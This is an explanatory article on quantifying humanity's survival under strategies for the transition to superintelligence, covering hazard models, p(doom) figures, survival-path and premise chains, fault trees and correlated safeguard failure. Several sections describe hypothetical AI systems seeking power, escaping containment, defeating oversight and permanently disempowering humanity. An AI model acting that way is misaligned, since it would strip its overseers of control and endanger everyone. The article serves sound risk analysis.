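# Estimating humanity's long-run survival under different strategies for the transition to advanced AI

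## What a survival analysis compares, and the terms it uses

Humanity can launch superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field) now, later or never. A survival analysis estimates how likely humanity is to last under each choice, and under more detailed versions of them, such as a race between companies, a slowdown that rival states can verify, an international treaty or a permanent ban. There is no record of earlier transitions to count, so analysts combine arguments, expert judgment and a little probability theory.

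Every choice carries risk. Launching a superintelligence could go wrong at once if it pursues goals that conflict with human survival and nobody can stop it. A world that never launches one still faces nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and whatever technologies come after them, without a superintelligence's help. A world that waits faces these background dangers first and the risks of the launch afterwards.

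Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares this position to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery may kill the patient. Without it, a small daily risk of a fatal cardiac event adds up, though a more skilful surgeon may become available. Bostrom offers the comparison in response to writers who liken the launch to Russian roulette, which a player can safely decline, whereas the patient is at risk either way. The analogy does not settle whether to launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, could accept it and still refuse the operation, since they think it almost certain to be fatal. Bostrom notes that even they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, so their ban is arguably a case of "later".

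A *strategy* is a course of action that some actor could adopt. A *scenario* is one way the world could turn out under that strategy, including everything that nobody chooses. A government can adopt the strategy of signing a treaty to halt AI development. It cannot adopt the scenario in which every other government keeps the treaty. What connects strategies to scenarios is *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that another holds, which mathematicians write P(A | B). The chance of survival under a strategy is an average over its scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is if the actor adopts the strategy:

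P(survival | strategy) = Σ P(scenario | strategy) × P(survival | scenario, strategy)

Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of holding. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if it holds, and a 60% chance if some signatory secretly builds a superintelligence. The chance of survival under the treaty strategy is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 81%. An analyst who likes the plan can easily make the mistake of quoting 95%, which is the chance of survival in the best scenario rather than under the strategy as a whole.

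### State risk and transition risk

*Transition risk*, which some authors call step risk, is the one-off chance of existential catastrophe from going through a change such as launching superintelligence. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though authors draw the line in different places.) Waiting adds *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids are the standard example. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the longer period includes an extra year in which it could hit.

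How dangerous a transition is generally doesn't depend on how long it takes, so the risk of a launch is not by itself a reason to hurry or delay it. Delay lowers the transition risk only if something improves in the meantime, such as methods for making the system safe.

Confusing state risk with transition risk can make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose the chance of catastrophe in a century is one in six. If all of that is state risk, and the world never leaves the vulnerable condition, humanity faces the same risk every century and its chance of surviving thirty centuries is (5/6)³⁰, or about 0.4%. If all of it is transition risk, humanity faces it only once, so the chance is about 83%, leaving other dangers aside.

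The mathematics of state risk comes from the statistics of patients and machine parts. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has yet occurred. The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the hazard rate added up over time; for a constant rate over t years it is simply h × t. The chance of surviving the whole period is

S = e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718… With a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, H reaches 0.1 after a century, and e^(−0.1) is 0.905, so humanity survives the century with probability 90.5%. Adding up a hundred annual risks would suggest 90%. That is slightly too low, because humanity can suffer the catastrophe only once, and a catastrophe in year 30 leaves nothing to lose in year 31. Over longer periods plain addition breaks down altogether. After 1,500 years it would give a 150% chance of catastrophe, where the formula gives 78%.

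A strategy that includes a launch needs both kinds of risk. If q is the transition risk at the moment of launch, then

S = e^(−H before launch) × (1 − q) × e^(−H after launch)

Waiting raises the hazard that accumulates before launch and may lower q. The last factor gets less attention than it deserves. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes it to be close to 1, reasoning that total existential risk would probably stop rising once a superintelligence exists, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals fit with human interests) can prevent all others. This is an assumption about the centuries after launch, and the survival estimate can depend heavily on it.

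### What counts as survival

The formulas work for any event an analyst defines as survival, and the choice of event can change the answer more than a revised input does. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes. In extinction, no human life remains. In near-extinction, the human population is drastically smaller for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems dominate so thoroughly that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. In a loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people considerable freedom in their personal lives. The paper counts the first three as failures to survive and loss of control alone as survival.

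In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes. They define permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, with no realistic way of regaining it, even if people go on living in material comfort. Cappelen and colleagues would count permanent, mild rule by AI systems as survival, while the Sienickis would count it as an existential catastrophe.

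*AI Survival Stories* notes that a stricter definition of doom makes doom less probable, and it invites readers to substitute their own definition. This does little harm to the paper's argument that the threat is significant. The definition matters more when comparing strategies, because changing it can affect their survival probabilities by different amounts. Suppose that a launch leads to extinction with probability 5%, near-extinction 2%, loss of autonomy 8% and loss of control 25%. Suppose that a halt, which leaves risks from secret projects and pandemics, leads to the same outcomes with probabilities of 10%, 4%, 1% and 1%. If only extinction counts as failure, the probability of survival is 95% with a launch and 90% with a halt. *AI Survival Stories* also counts near-extinction and loss of autonomy, which puts both strategies at 85%. If loss of control counts too, the launch falls to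 60% and the halt to 84%. Two analysts who agree on all these probabilities could therefore recommend opposite policies because they define failure differently.

Some cases don't fit any definition well, such as a future in which people upload their minds and merge with their AI creations. Cappelen and colleagues are inclined to count this as survival, as a special case of AI systems whose goals spare humanity. They also quote the jurist Richard Posner's observation that we regard early hominids as extinct and do not say that they became us. An analyst who gives much weight to such futures has to state whether they count as survival, since the choice could move a large share of the probability between survival and extinction.

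### How long humanity has to last

A probability of survival also needs an end date. In September 2026, AI researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might kill off humanity within the next decade, as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated risks over a century. Cappelen and colleagues chose a few thousand years.

To see what the horizon does, suppose that the background hazard rate is 0.1% a year, that a launch today carries a transition risk of 20%, that twenty years of safety work would halve this, and that after a successful launch the hazard rate drops to 0.001% a year. The chances of survival are then:

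| Strategy | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 80% | 80% | 78% |
| Launch in 20 years | 99% | 88% | 86% |
| Never launch | 99% | 90% | 5% |

Every column uses the same inputs. After ten years, the delayed launch and the permanent halt have identical results because the delayed launch has not happened yet. After a century, the halt is slightly ahead. The delayed launch overtakes it at around year 126, and after three thousand years the halt is far behind every other strategy.

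The right-hand column rests on two assumptions that a defender of the halt need not accept. The first is that people without a superintelligence would face the same background hazard for three thousand years without learning to reduce it. The second is that a superintelligence would cut that hazard a hundredfold. These assumptions make little difference within a decade but determine the ranking over thousands of years, which is a reason to state and defend each one separately.

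Long horizons also raise the standard that a route to survival has to meet. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that doubts about whether today's methods can ever produce human-level AI may matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. A ban on dangerous AI research that lasted eleven years would be a complete success on a ten-year horizon, but over the long term, in their account, a ban has to be an equilibrium that governments and companies maintain for thousands of years despite a constant temptation to defect. Human oversight of powerful systems has to be close to perfect, because small, partly independent risks accumulate.

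### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

Most published estimates are a single number, p(doom), the speaker's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They range from near 0% to near 100%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Axios lists Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. His two figures imply survival chances of 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has given 10% to 20%, but told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is making a wild guess.

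Some of this scatter is real disagreement about AI. Some of it arises because people are answering different questions, as a few well-known figures show when one writes out what each refers to:

| Estimate | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, about 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | This century | Humanity makes serious efforts at safety |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, median 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None in the question | None in the question |
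| Cappelen and colleagues, at least 5% | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy, through AI | A few thousand years | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 10% to 25% | A "catastrophic outcome" | None reported | None reported |

The survey's 5% and the philosophers' 5% measure different things. The survey's figure is the median answer to a question with no end date, while the philosophers' figure is a lower bound on the probability of an event that could happen at any time over millennia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each figure also depends on its author's own views about timing, how difficult alignment is, and how well governments will cope.

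An estimate can be attached to the wrong event when another author cites it. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at about one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports this as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but existential catastrophe also includes futures in which people are still alive.

Differences in the conditions that estimates assume cause at least as much confusion. McAleese points out that Ord's 10% estimate for AI already allows for the safety work that Ord expects humanity to do. McAleese guesses 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022 with that year's knowledge, and thinks the figure could be 90% or higher if nobody had done any alignment work. A reader could accept all three estimates without contradiction, and could honestly report p(doom) as 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the conditions assumed.

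Answers also depend on the wording of the question and on who is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2023 survey, in which 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience, the median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), lists several likely reasons for the difference: a self-selected audience, answers in bands instead of free numbers, more than two years of AI progress, and the word "unimpeded", which the organisers had added in brackets. The word may have led people to answer for a future in which nobody slows AI down, instead of the future they expect. Its effect cannot be determined from the data because so many other things changed at the same time.

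A deeper problem with using an unconditional p(doom) to choose between strategies is that it mixes the danger of each strategy with a forecast of which one the world will follow. Suppose two experts agree that a race would end in catastrophe with probability 40%, and a treaty with probability 10%. One thinks a treaty is 80% likely and reports a p(doom) of 16%. The other thinks it is 20% likely and reports 34%. Yet they don't disagree about what governments should do. Two people who both report 20% might also disagree completely about whether a treaty would help. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the probability of doom conditional on a strategy may be the more relevant measure for decisions about safety.

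Even a conditional p(doom) counts only catastrophes that AI causes. A strategy of never building superintelligence therefore scores almost perfectly by definition, as long as the halt holds, even if nuclear war or engineered disease wipes out humanity. A fair comparison between a halt and a launch has to include survival of every danger that the choice affects.

### From estimating danger to comparing strategies

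The distinction between state risk and step risk, which underlies these comparisons, is usually credited to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that Ord took it up in *The Precipice* under the name transition risk. Ord also estimated the risk from a list of dangers, with AI contributing about ten percentage points of a one in six total for the century. Such a total shows how dangerous the century is, but not whether to speed up or slow down the transition to advanced AI.

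Binder and then McAleese asked that question directly, weighing the risk of a launch against the risks that accumulate while the world waits. McAleese complained that most earlier research had tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and had paid little attention to which date would be best. In 2025, Cappelen and colleagues started from the assumption that humanity will be destroyed and asked what could prevent it. Kate Vredenburgh observes in a reply to them that most debates instead assume humanity will carry on and then ask how likely a catastrophe is. In 2026, Bostrom also compared launch dates, but by the expected length and quality of life of people now alive, which is a different goal from the survival of the species and can favour a different date.

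To rank strategies, an analyst first defines survival, the time horizon and the dangers that count, then divides survival into steps or routes and estimates the conditional probability of each. With those estimates, the analyst can compare the strategies, allowing for how rivals and governments would respond to each. The analyst then extends the result past the transition to the end of the chosen horizon, and tests whether the ranking holds when the inputs and the form of the model change. The definitions come first because an analyst who decides only near the end that loss of control counts as failure will have to estimate most of the probabilities again.

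## Breaking survival into a chain of conditional probabilities

Few people have a reliable sense of whether humanity's chance of surviving AI is 60% or 95%. They may do better with narrower questions, such as whether governments could keep a ban in force, or whether engineers could catch a dangerous system before it acted. The chain rule of probability combines the answers. For four events A, B, C and D, the chance that all of them happen is

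P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

The rule is exact whether or not the events are independent, but each factor must be conditional on all the earlier events. The last factor is the chance of D given that A, B and C have happened, which may be very different from the chance of D as things look today. Most disputes about such calculations are about whether anyone can estimate these probabilities well.

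### Four paths to survival

Cappelen and colleagues start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival, either as rogue systems or in the hands of terrorists. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Each can be false in two ways, which gives four "survival stories," as Cappelen and colleagues call them.

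| Survival path | How humanity survives | Main obstacle, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it, suggest that the barriers will give way |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | The whole world has to agree, though each country and company would gain from continuing |
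| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to spare humanity | Scarce resources, and human attempts to control AI, bring its goals into conflict with ours |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

AI destroys humanity only if all four paths fail. The authors compare this to tossing up to four biased coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives and the game ends. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second, and so on. Writing s₁ to s₄ for the chance that each path works, given that the earlier ones have failed,

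P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

The conditions also prevent double counting. Scientific barriers and a ban might both exist, and it would be hard to say which saved humanity. In the preprint, Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway whom either of two shipping companies might rescue. The second company adds to the castaway's chances only if it would send a boat when the first did not.

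The authors work through five imaginary forecasters:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau works | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau works | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment works | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight works | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **AI destroys humanity** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |

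These totals are correct, but the preprint contains three errors near them, all of which remain in the journal version. First, Cappelen and colleagues put the risk for a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each path a chance between 5% and 25%, at roughly 24% to 81%. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 31.6% (0.75⁴). A 24% risk would correspond to a 30% chance for each path. Second, they write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction. Their probabilities of survival are 99.99% and 34.39%, so the optimist's is only about 2.9 times as high. Third, the formula in their table's caption multiplies the chances of success instead of the chances of failure, which would give a 65.61% risk for the strong optimist and 0.01% for the pessimist.

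None of these slips affects the main conclusion that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". The authors also argue for it by considering someone who gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance, which leaves at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, that person must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work. The authors call this quite a strong attitude, but it requires only a 50% chance that alignment works and a 50% chance that oversight works if alignment fails. Similarly, giving each of the four paths a 53% chance of working if the earlier ones fail lowers the risk to 4.9%. The 5% floor therefore depends on the authors' case against the individual paths, since a fairly mild optimist can go below it using the same arithmetic.

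When choosing a strategy, how the chance of survival is split between the paths can matter more than the total. The alignment fan gives extremely powerful AI a 72% chance of arriving (0.9 × 0.8) and, if it arrives, a 30% chance of destroying humanity (0.5 × 0.6). The cultural plateau fan gives a similar chance of arrival, 66.5%, but a 72% chance of destruction if it arrives. If a race made arrival certain and changed nothing else, the overall risk of destruction would rise by about 8 percentage points for the alignment fan and 24 for the cultural plateau fan.

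The model also assumes that there are no other paths to survival, though the authors mention a few that fit it badly, including rescue by God or aliens, endless good luck, and a stalemate between rival AI systems. A fifth path with a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%. Like any p(doom), the total counts only destruction by AI, so a nuclear war that killed everyone before powerful AI arrived would be counted as a plateau, and so as survival. The authors suggest subtracting such cases from the survival paths, but leave this to the reader.

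### Six premises that must all hold

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the danger as a chain of six premises that together imply a catastrophe by 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people.

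| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power against human wishes but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
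| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for disempowerment, reduce the total most. On the first, Carlsmith was unsure how often a dangerous system would still look attractive, since testing would expose many problems and developers would face lawsuits and public anger. On the second, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of humanity permanently losing control.

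In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises are enough to produce that increase. For example, if the first five have probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the sixth stays at 95%, the product is 10.4%.

This chain has the same mathematical form as the four-path model, although it lists what has to go wrong instead of what could go right. The negation of each premise is a way to survive. An appendix to Carlsmith's report restates the argument this way, with chances of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% that humanity escapes at each step, which gives the same result. The totals of the two models are still not comparable, since Carlsmith stops at 2070 and counts only catastrophes from AI systems that seek power, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and include misuse.

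### Fault trees

A single chain cannot represent a danger that has several possible causes at each step. Engineers handle such cases with fault trees, which they have long used to study the safety of nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts from an accident and branches down into its possible causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

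Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a tree of this kind, called ASI-PATH, for a superintelligence that emerges when an AI repeatedly improves itself. Near the top are six conditions, all of which are necessary for a catastrophe:

- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds the initial "seed" AI.
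- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Further down, OR gates add alternative routes. For example, someone could build the seed AI by designing it from scratch or by copying a human brain into a computer. Copying a brain requires scanning, translation and simulation, so an AND gate joins these three steps.

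Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. Their tree is still useful for showing how much depends on the gates. In one place they were unsure which gate to draw and wrote "AND/OR?" instead. They list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into the seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and keeping those goals stable as it improves itself. If any one measure would be enough, the designers fail only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are necessary, the designers fail when any one fails, which is an OR gate. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that the designers fail is 6.25% with an AND gate and 93.75% with an OR gate. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the tree. With equal weights, the overall chance of failure is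 50%, which mostly reflects ignorance about how the measures fit together.

AND and OR gates are easy to confuse even without this kind of uncertainty. The same paper says containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if nobody can contain the resulting superintelligence. Its next sentence restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. If the two events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the probability of failure is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

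### Ways to die and ways to live

Which items an analyst lists can raise or lower the total, depending on whether the items are alternatives or joint requirements. The table shows the result when the analyst gives each item a 50% chance, conditional on the items before it.

| What the analyst lists | Risk with four items | Risk with ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that must all hold for catastrophe | 6.25% | 0.1% |
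| Paths to survival, any one of which is enough | 6.25% | 0.1% |
| Routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough | 93.75% | 99.9% |
| Requirements for survival, all of which humanity must meet | 93.75% | 99.9% |

People who are unsure tend to give probabilities near the middle of the scale, even though no careful analyst would answer 50% every time. Their overall estimate then depends heavily on the length and form of the list, when it should depend on evidence.

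Listing the ways humanity could survive can also change who seems to owe an explanation. Critics can call stories about how AI destroys humanity speculative. Cappelen and colleagues chose to list survival paths partly because optimists then have to explain how humanity will survive, and those explanations may be speculative too. This makes survival look harder, although every path on the list lowers the calculated risk.

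Listing routes to catastrophe also has a problem, because the routes overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss misaligned AI systems, harmful use by people, failures within organisations and competition that leads companies to deploy unsafe systems. If each had an independent 5% probability of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 18.5%. But competition may cause an organisation to fail, and that failure may let a misaligned system loose. The Sienickis therefore decline to combine the routes into a single number without a model of how they interact.

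One safeguard is to estimate the same risk in more than one way. An analyst who gets 5% from a list of premises and 40% from a list of routes to the same outcome has contradictory beliefs and needs to work out which to give up.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects this style of estimation altogether and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research), illustrates it with an election forecast. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

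The low forecast in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. Silver more likely went wrong on the last two stages. A candidate who has survived the first four is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver seems not to have taken this into account.

Yudkowsky describes three ways such estimates go wrong. First, people multiply the probabilities they hold today instead of conditional ones, and even when they know to use conditional ones, they don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Second, they treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Third, they avoid assigning very high probabilities to stages, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely, which tempts anyone who wants a sceptical conclusion. He calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises against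 ever using it.

If he is right, Carlsmith probably underestimates the danger, as do Cappelen and colleagues, since both multiply the probabilities of a series of things that all have to go wrong. Such an underestimate would weaken a claim that the risk is negligible more than a claim that it is at least 5%.

The chain rule is a theorem, so the dispute is about the numbers people put into it. One example Yudkowsky had called especially bad was Jeff Kaufman's calculation of whether people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, and that he knew of no alternative route with a significant chance of working. He accepted that an early version had contained too many categories of "other" failure, which together came to 75%. He also agreed that such predictions should be taken less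 seriously because it is very hard to put oneself in the position of someone who has seen several surprising things happen.

Kaufman nevertheless recommends the method, because it makes people think through the steps. He points out that people regularly use it to estimate conversion rates, such as the share of a website's visitors who buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the final figure. That is good evidence for the method where data exist. A shop can count how many of the customers who reached the checkout went on to pay, so its figures are automatically conditional. There are no such data on how often alignment is solved after a ban on AI fails.

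Carlsmith replies in his report that a short argument can hide how many things have to be true, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he restated his six premises as three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. He doubts that this proves much, since he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent. He accepts the point about alternative routes. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises.

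These replies justify using a chain, but it is still hard to condition on events that nobody has seen. It is hardest when a single unknown fact affects every step.

### Common causes

A *common cause* is a fact that makes several safeguards fail together. Suppose that the world is either easy or hard, with equal probability. In an easy world, each of four survival paths has a 90% chance of working. In a hard world, each has a 10% chance. Seen from today, every path has a 50% chance, and someone who treats the paths as independent will calculate a risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The true risk is

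0.5 × 0.1⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 32.8%

which is more than five times as high. Almost all of it comes from the hard world.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses conditional probabilities. When the first path fails, this is strong evidence that the world is hard, and so the second path is much less likely to work than it seemed at the outset:

| Path | Probability that the world is hard, given the failures so far | Chance that the path works |
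|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 90% | 18% |
| Third | 98.8% | 11.0% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 10.1% |

Multiplying the four chances of failure gives 32.8% again. An analyst who enters 50% in every row makes the mistake Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

Common causes of failure are especially important for companies that rely on several imperfect safeguards (defence in depth). Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of the safeguards add no protection.

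To see where real methods fall between these extremes, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them. Six of the techniques are vulnerable if AI systems carry over what they learned in safety training to new situations in dangerous ways. Training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one are the easiest to apply to today's models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Debate (two AI systems argue before a human judge) and representation engineering (adjusting a model's internal activity directly) complement each other well, because only dangerous generalisation from training threatens both. The comparison, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on theoretical judgments and gives no measured correlations. It does support their advice that a less reliable method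 can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. For example, if one safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding a second that fails independently 30% of the time reduces the risk to 3%. Adding one that fails only 10% of the time, but always together with the first, leaves the risk at 10%.

The four survival paths also have causes in common. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to them as structurally independent, but concede in the preprint that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. Both depend on fallible people and equipment, and an AI in conflict with humanity would be harder to control and to align. In Carlsmith's chain, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities could also be a common cause. He gives some weight to the hopes that smaller accidents will alert people in time and that people could still contain a trillion-dollar disaster. Both hopes are weaker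 if everything happens quickly.

Dependence can also reduce the risk. Frightening evidence that alignment is hard might make a ban more likely, which is why Cappelen and colleagues propose using accidents to win support for one. Suppose hard and easy worlds are equally likely, and a ban has a 90% chance of success in a hard world and 10% in an easy one, while alignment has a 10% chance in a hard world and 90% in an easy one. Both then fail only 9% of the time, against 25% if they were independent. A common cause also lowers the total risk from several separate routes to catastrophe, because the disasters tend to occur in the same worlds. If four routes each have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe in a hard world and 10% in an easy one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67%, against 94% if the routes were independent with the same 50% overall chance each.

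### Overlapping endpoints and recovery

The end of the chain needs the same care, because there may be several kinds of permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction, collapse and disempowerment, which can overlap. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of them, its chance of avoiding all three is between 70% (if no two ever occur together) and 90% (if the three always occur together). Multiplying the separate chances gives 72.9%, but this assumes independence. Narrowing the range requires some account of how the outcomes are related.

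A disaster may also be terrible without being permanent. Let p be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, and let Q be the probability that humanity then avoids every permanent endpoint, whether by limiting the damage or by recovering from it. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total existential risk as

p × (1 − Q) + g

where g is the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without any such catastrophe. They give no numbers. If p is 20%, Q is 70% and g is 4%, the total risk is 6% + 4%, or 10%. An analyst who forgot about recovery would get 24%, and one who forgot about g would get 6%.

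The second omission is easy to make because most chains contain a disaster. Institutions might hand over one decision after another to AI systems, for sensible reasons each time, until people could not realistically take them back. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, so such a peaceful handover could fall outside his chain. His fifth premise does allow for people stopping a disaster in time, leaving a 60% chance that it never permanently disempowers humanity.

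An estimate of Q must assume that the safeguards have already failed. The institutions, power grids and communications that people would need for recovery may be the same ones that were supposed to prevent the catastrophe. A value of Q based on ordinary disasters, which left most of these intact, is therefore likely to be too high. Evidence that recovery will be slow isn't evidence that it will never happen. If a model predicts that civilisation will not have recovered after a century, the Sienickis would have the analyst report that result and give a separate reason for any claim that it never will.

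A better strategy can also have a lower Q. Suppose that, of the 20% chance of catastrophe, 14 percentage points are recoverable and 6 are permanent. A new safety measure removes 10 of the recoverable points and 1 of the permanent ones. Q falls from 70% to 44% because a larger share of the remaining risk is permanent. Yet the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe has fallen from 6% to 5%, and the chance of any catastrophe has fallen from 20% to 9%.

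## Where the input probabilities come from

The probabilities in a chain vary widely in how much evidence supports them. Scientists can check estimates of natural extinction risk against hundreds of thousands of years of human survival. They have about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons and very little with engineered diseases. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so analysts estimating the risk from AI have only arguments and other people's opinions to go on.

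### Natural extinction

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if nature posed a serious threat to our species every century. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this observation into a limit on the yearly risk. They assumed a constant hazard rate and asked which values fit the record. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 it would have a one in ten chance, so higher rates are merely unlikely. Longer records give tighter limits:

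| Record of survival | Extinction risk per century that leaves a 1 in 10 chance of such a record | Risk per century that leaves a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 0.01% | 0.07% |

A species' record of survival can make extinction seem less likely than it was, because only species that survive can study their past. If science always takes a very long time to develop, any species that studies its past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world was. To test for this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to their model, such as the invention of language or writing, that humans had to pass before they could study their own history. If the step happens at random, the bias is small, and the upper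 limits on extinction risk for modern humans rise by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is on average. This is because, where extinction is frequent, the few species that develop science mostly do so early and so find a short record.

The argument fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop. If that time is 200,000 years, every species that asks the question will find a record of at least 200,000 years, so the record is no evidence of how great the danger is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. With an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, humans would have had about a one in 485 million chance of surviving 200,000 years (the paper has one in 200 million). It would be odd to allow for that much luck but rule out an earlier start on science. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour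 became widespread in Europe.

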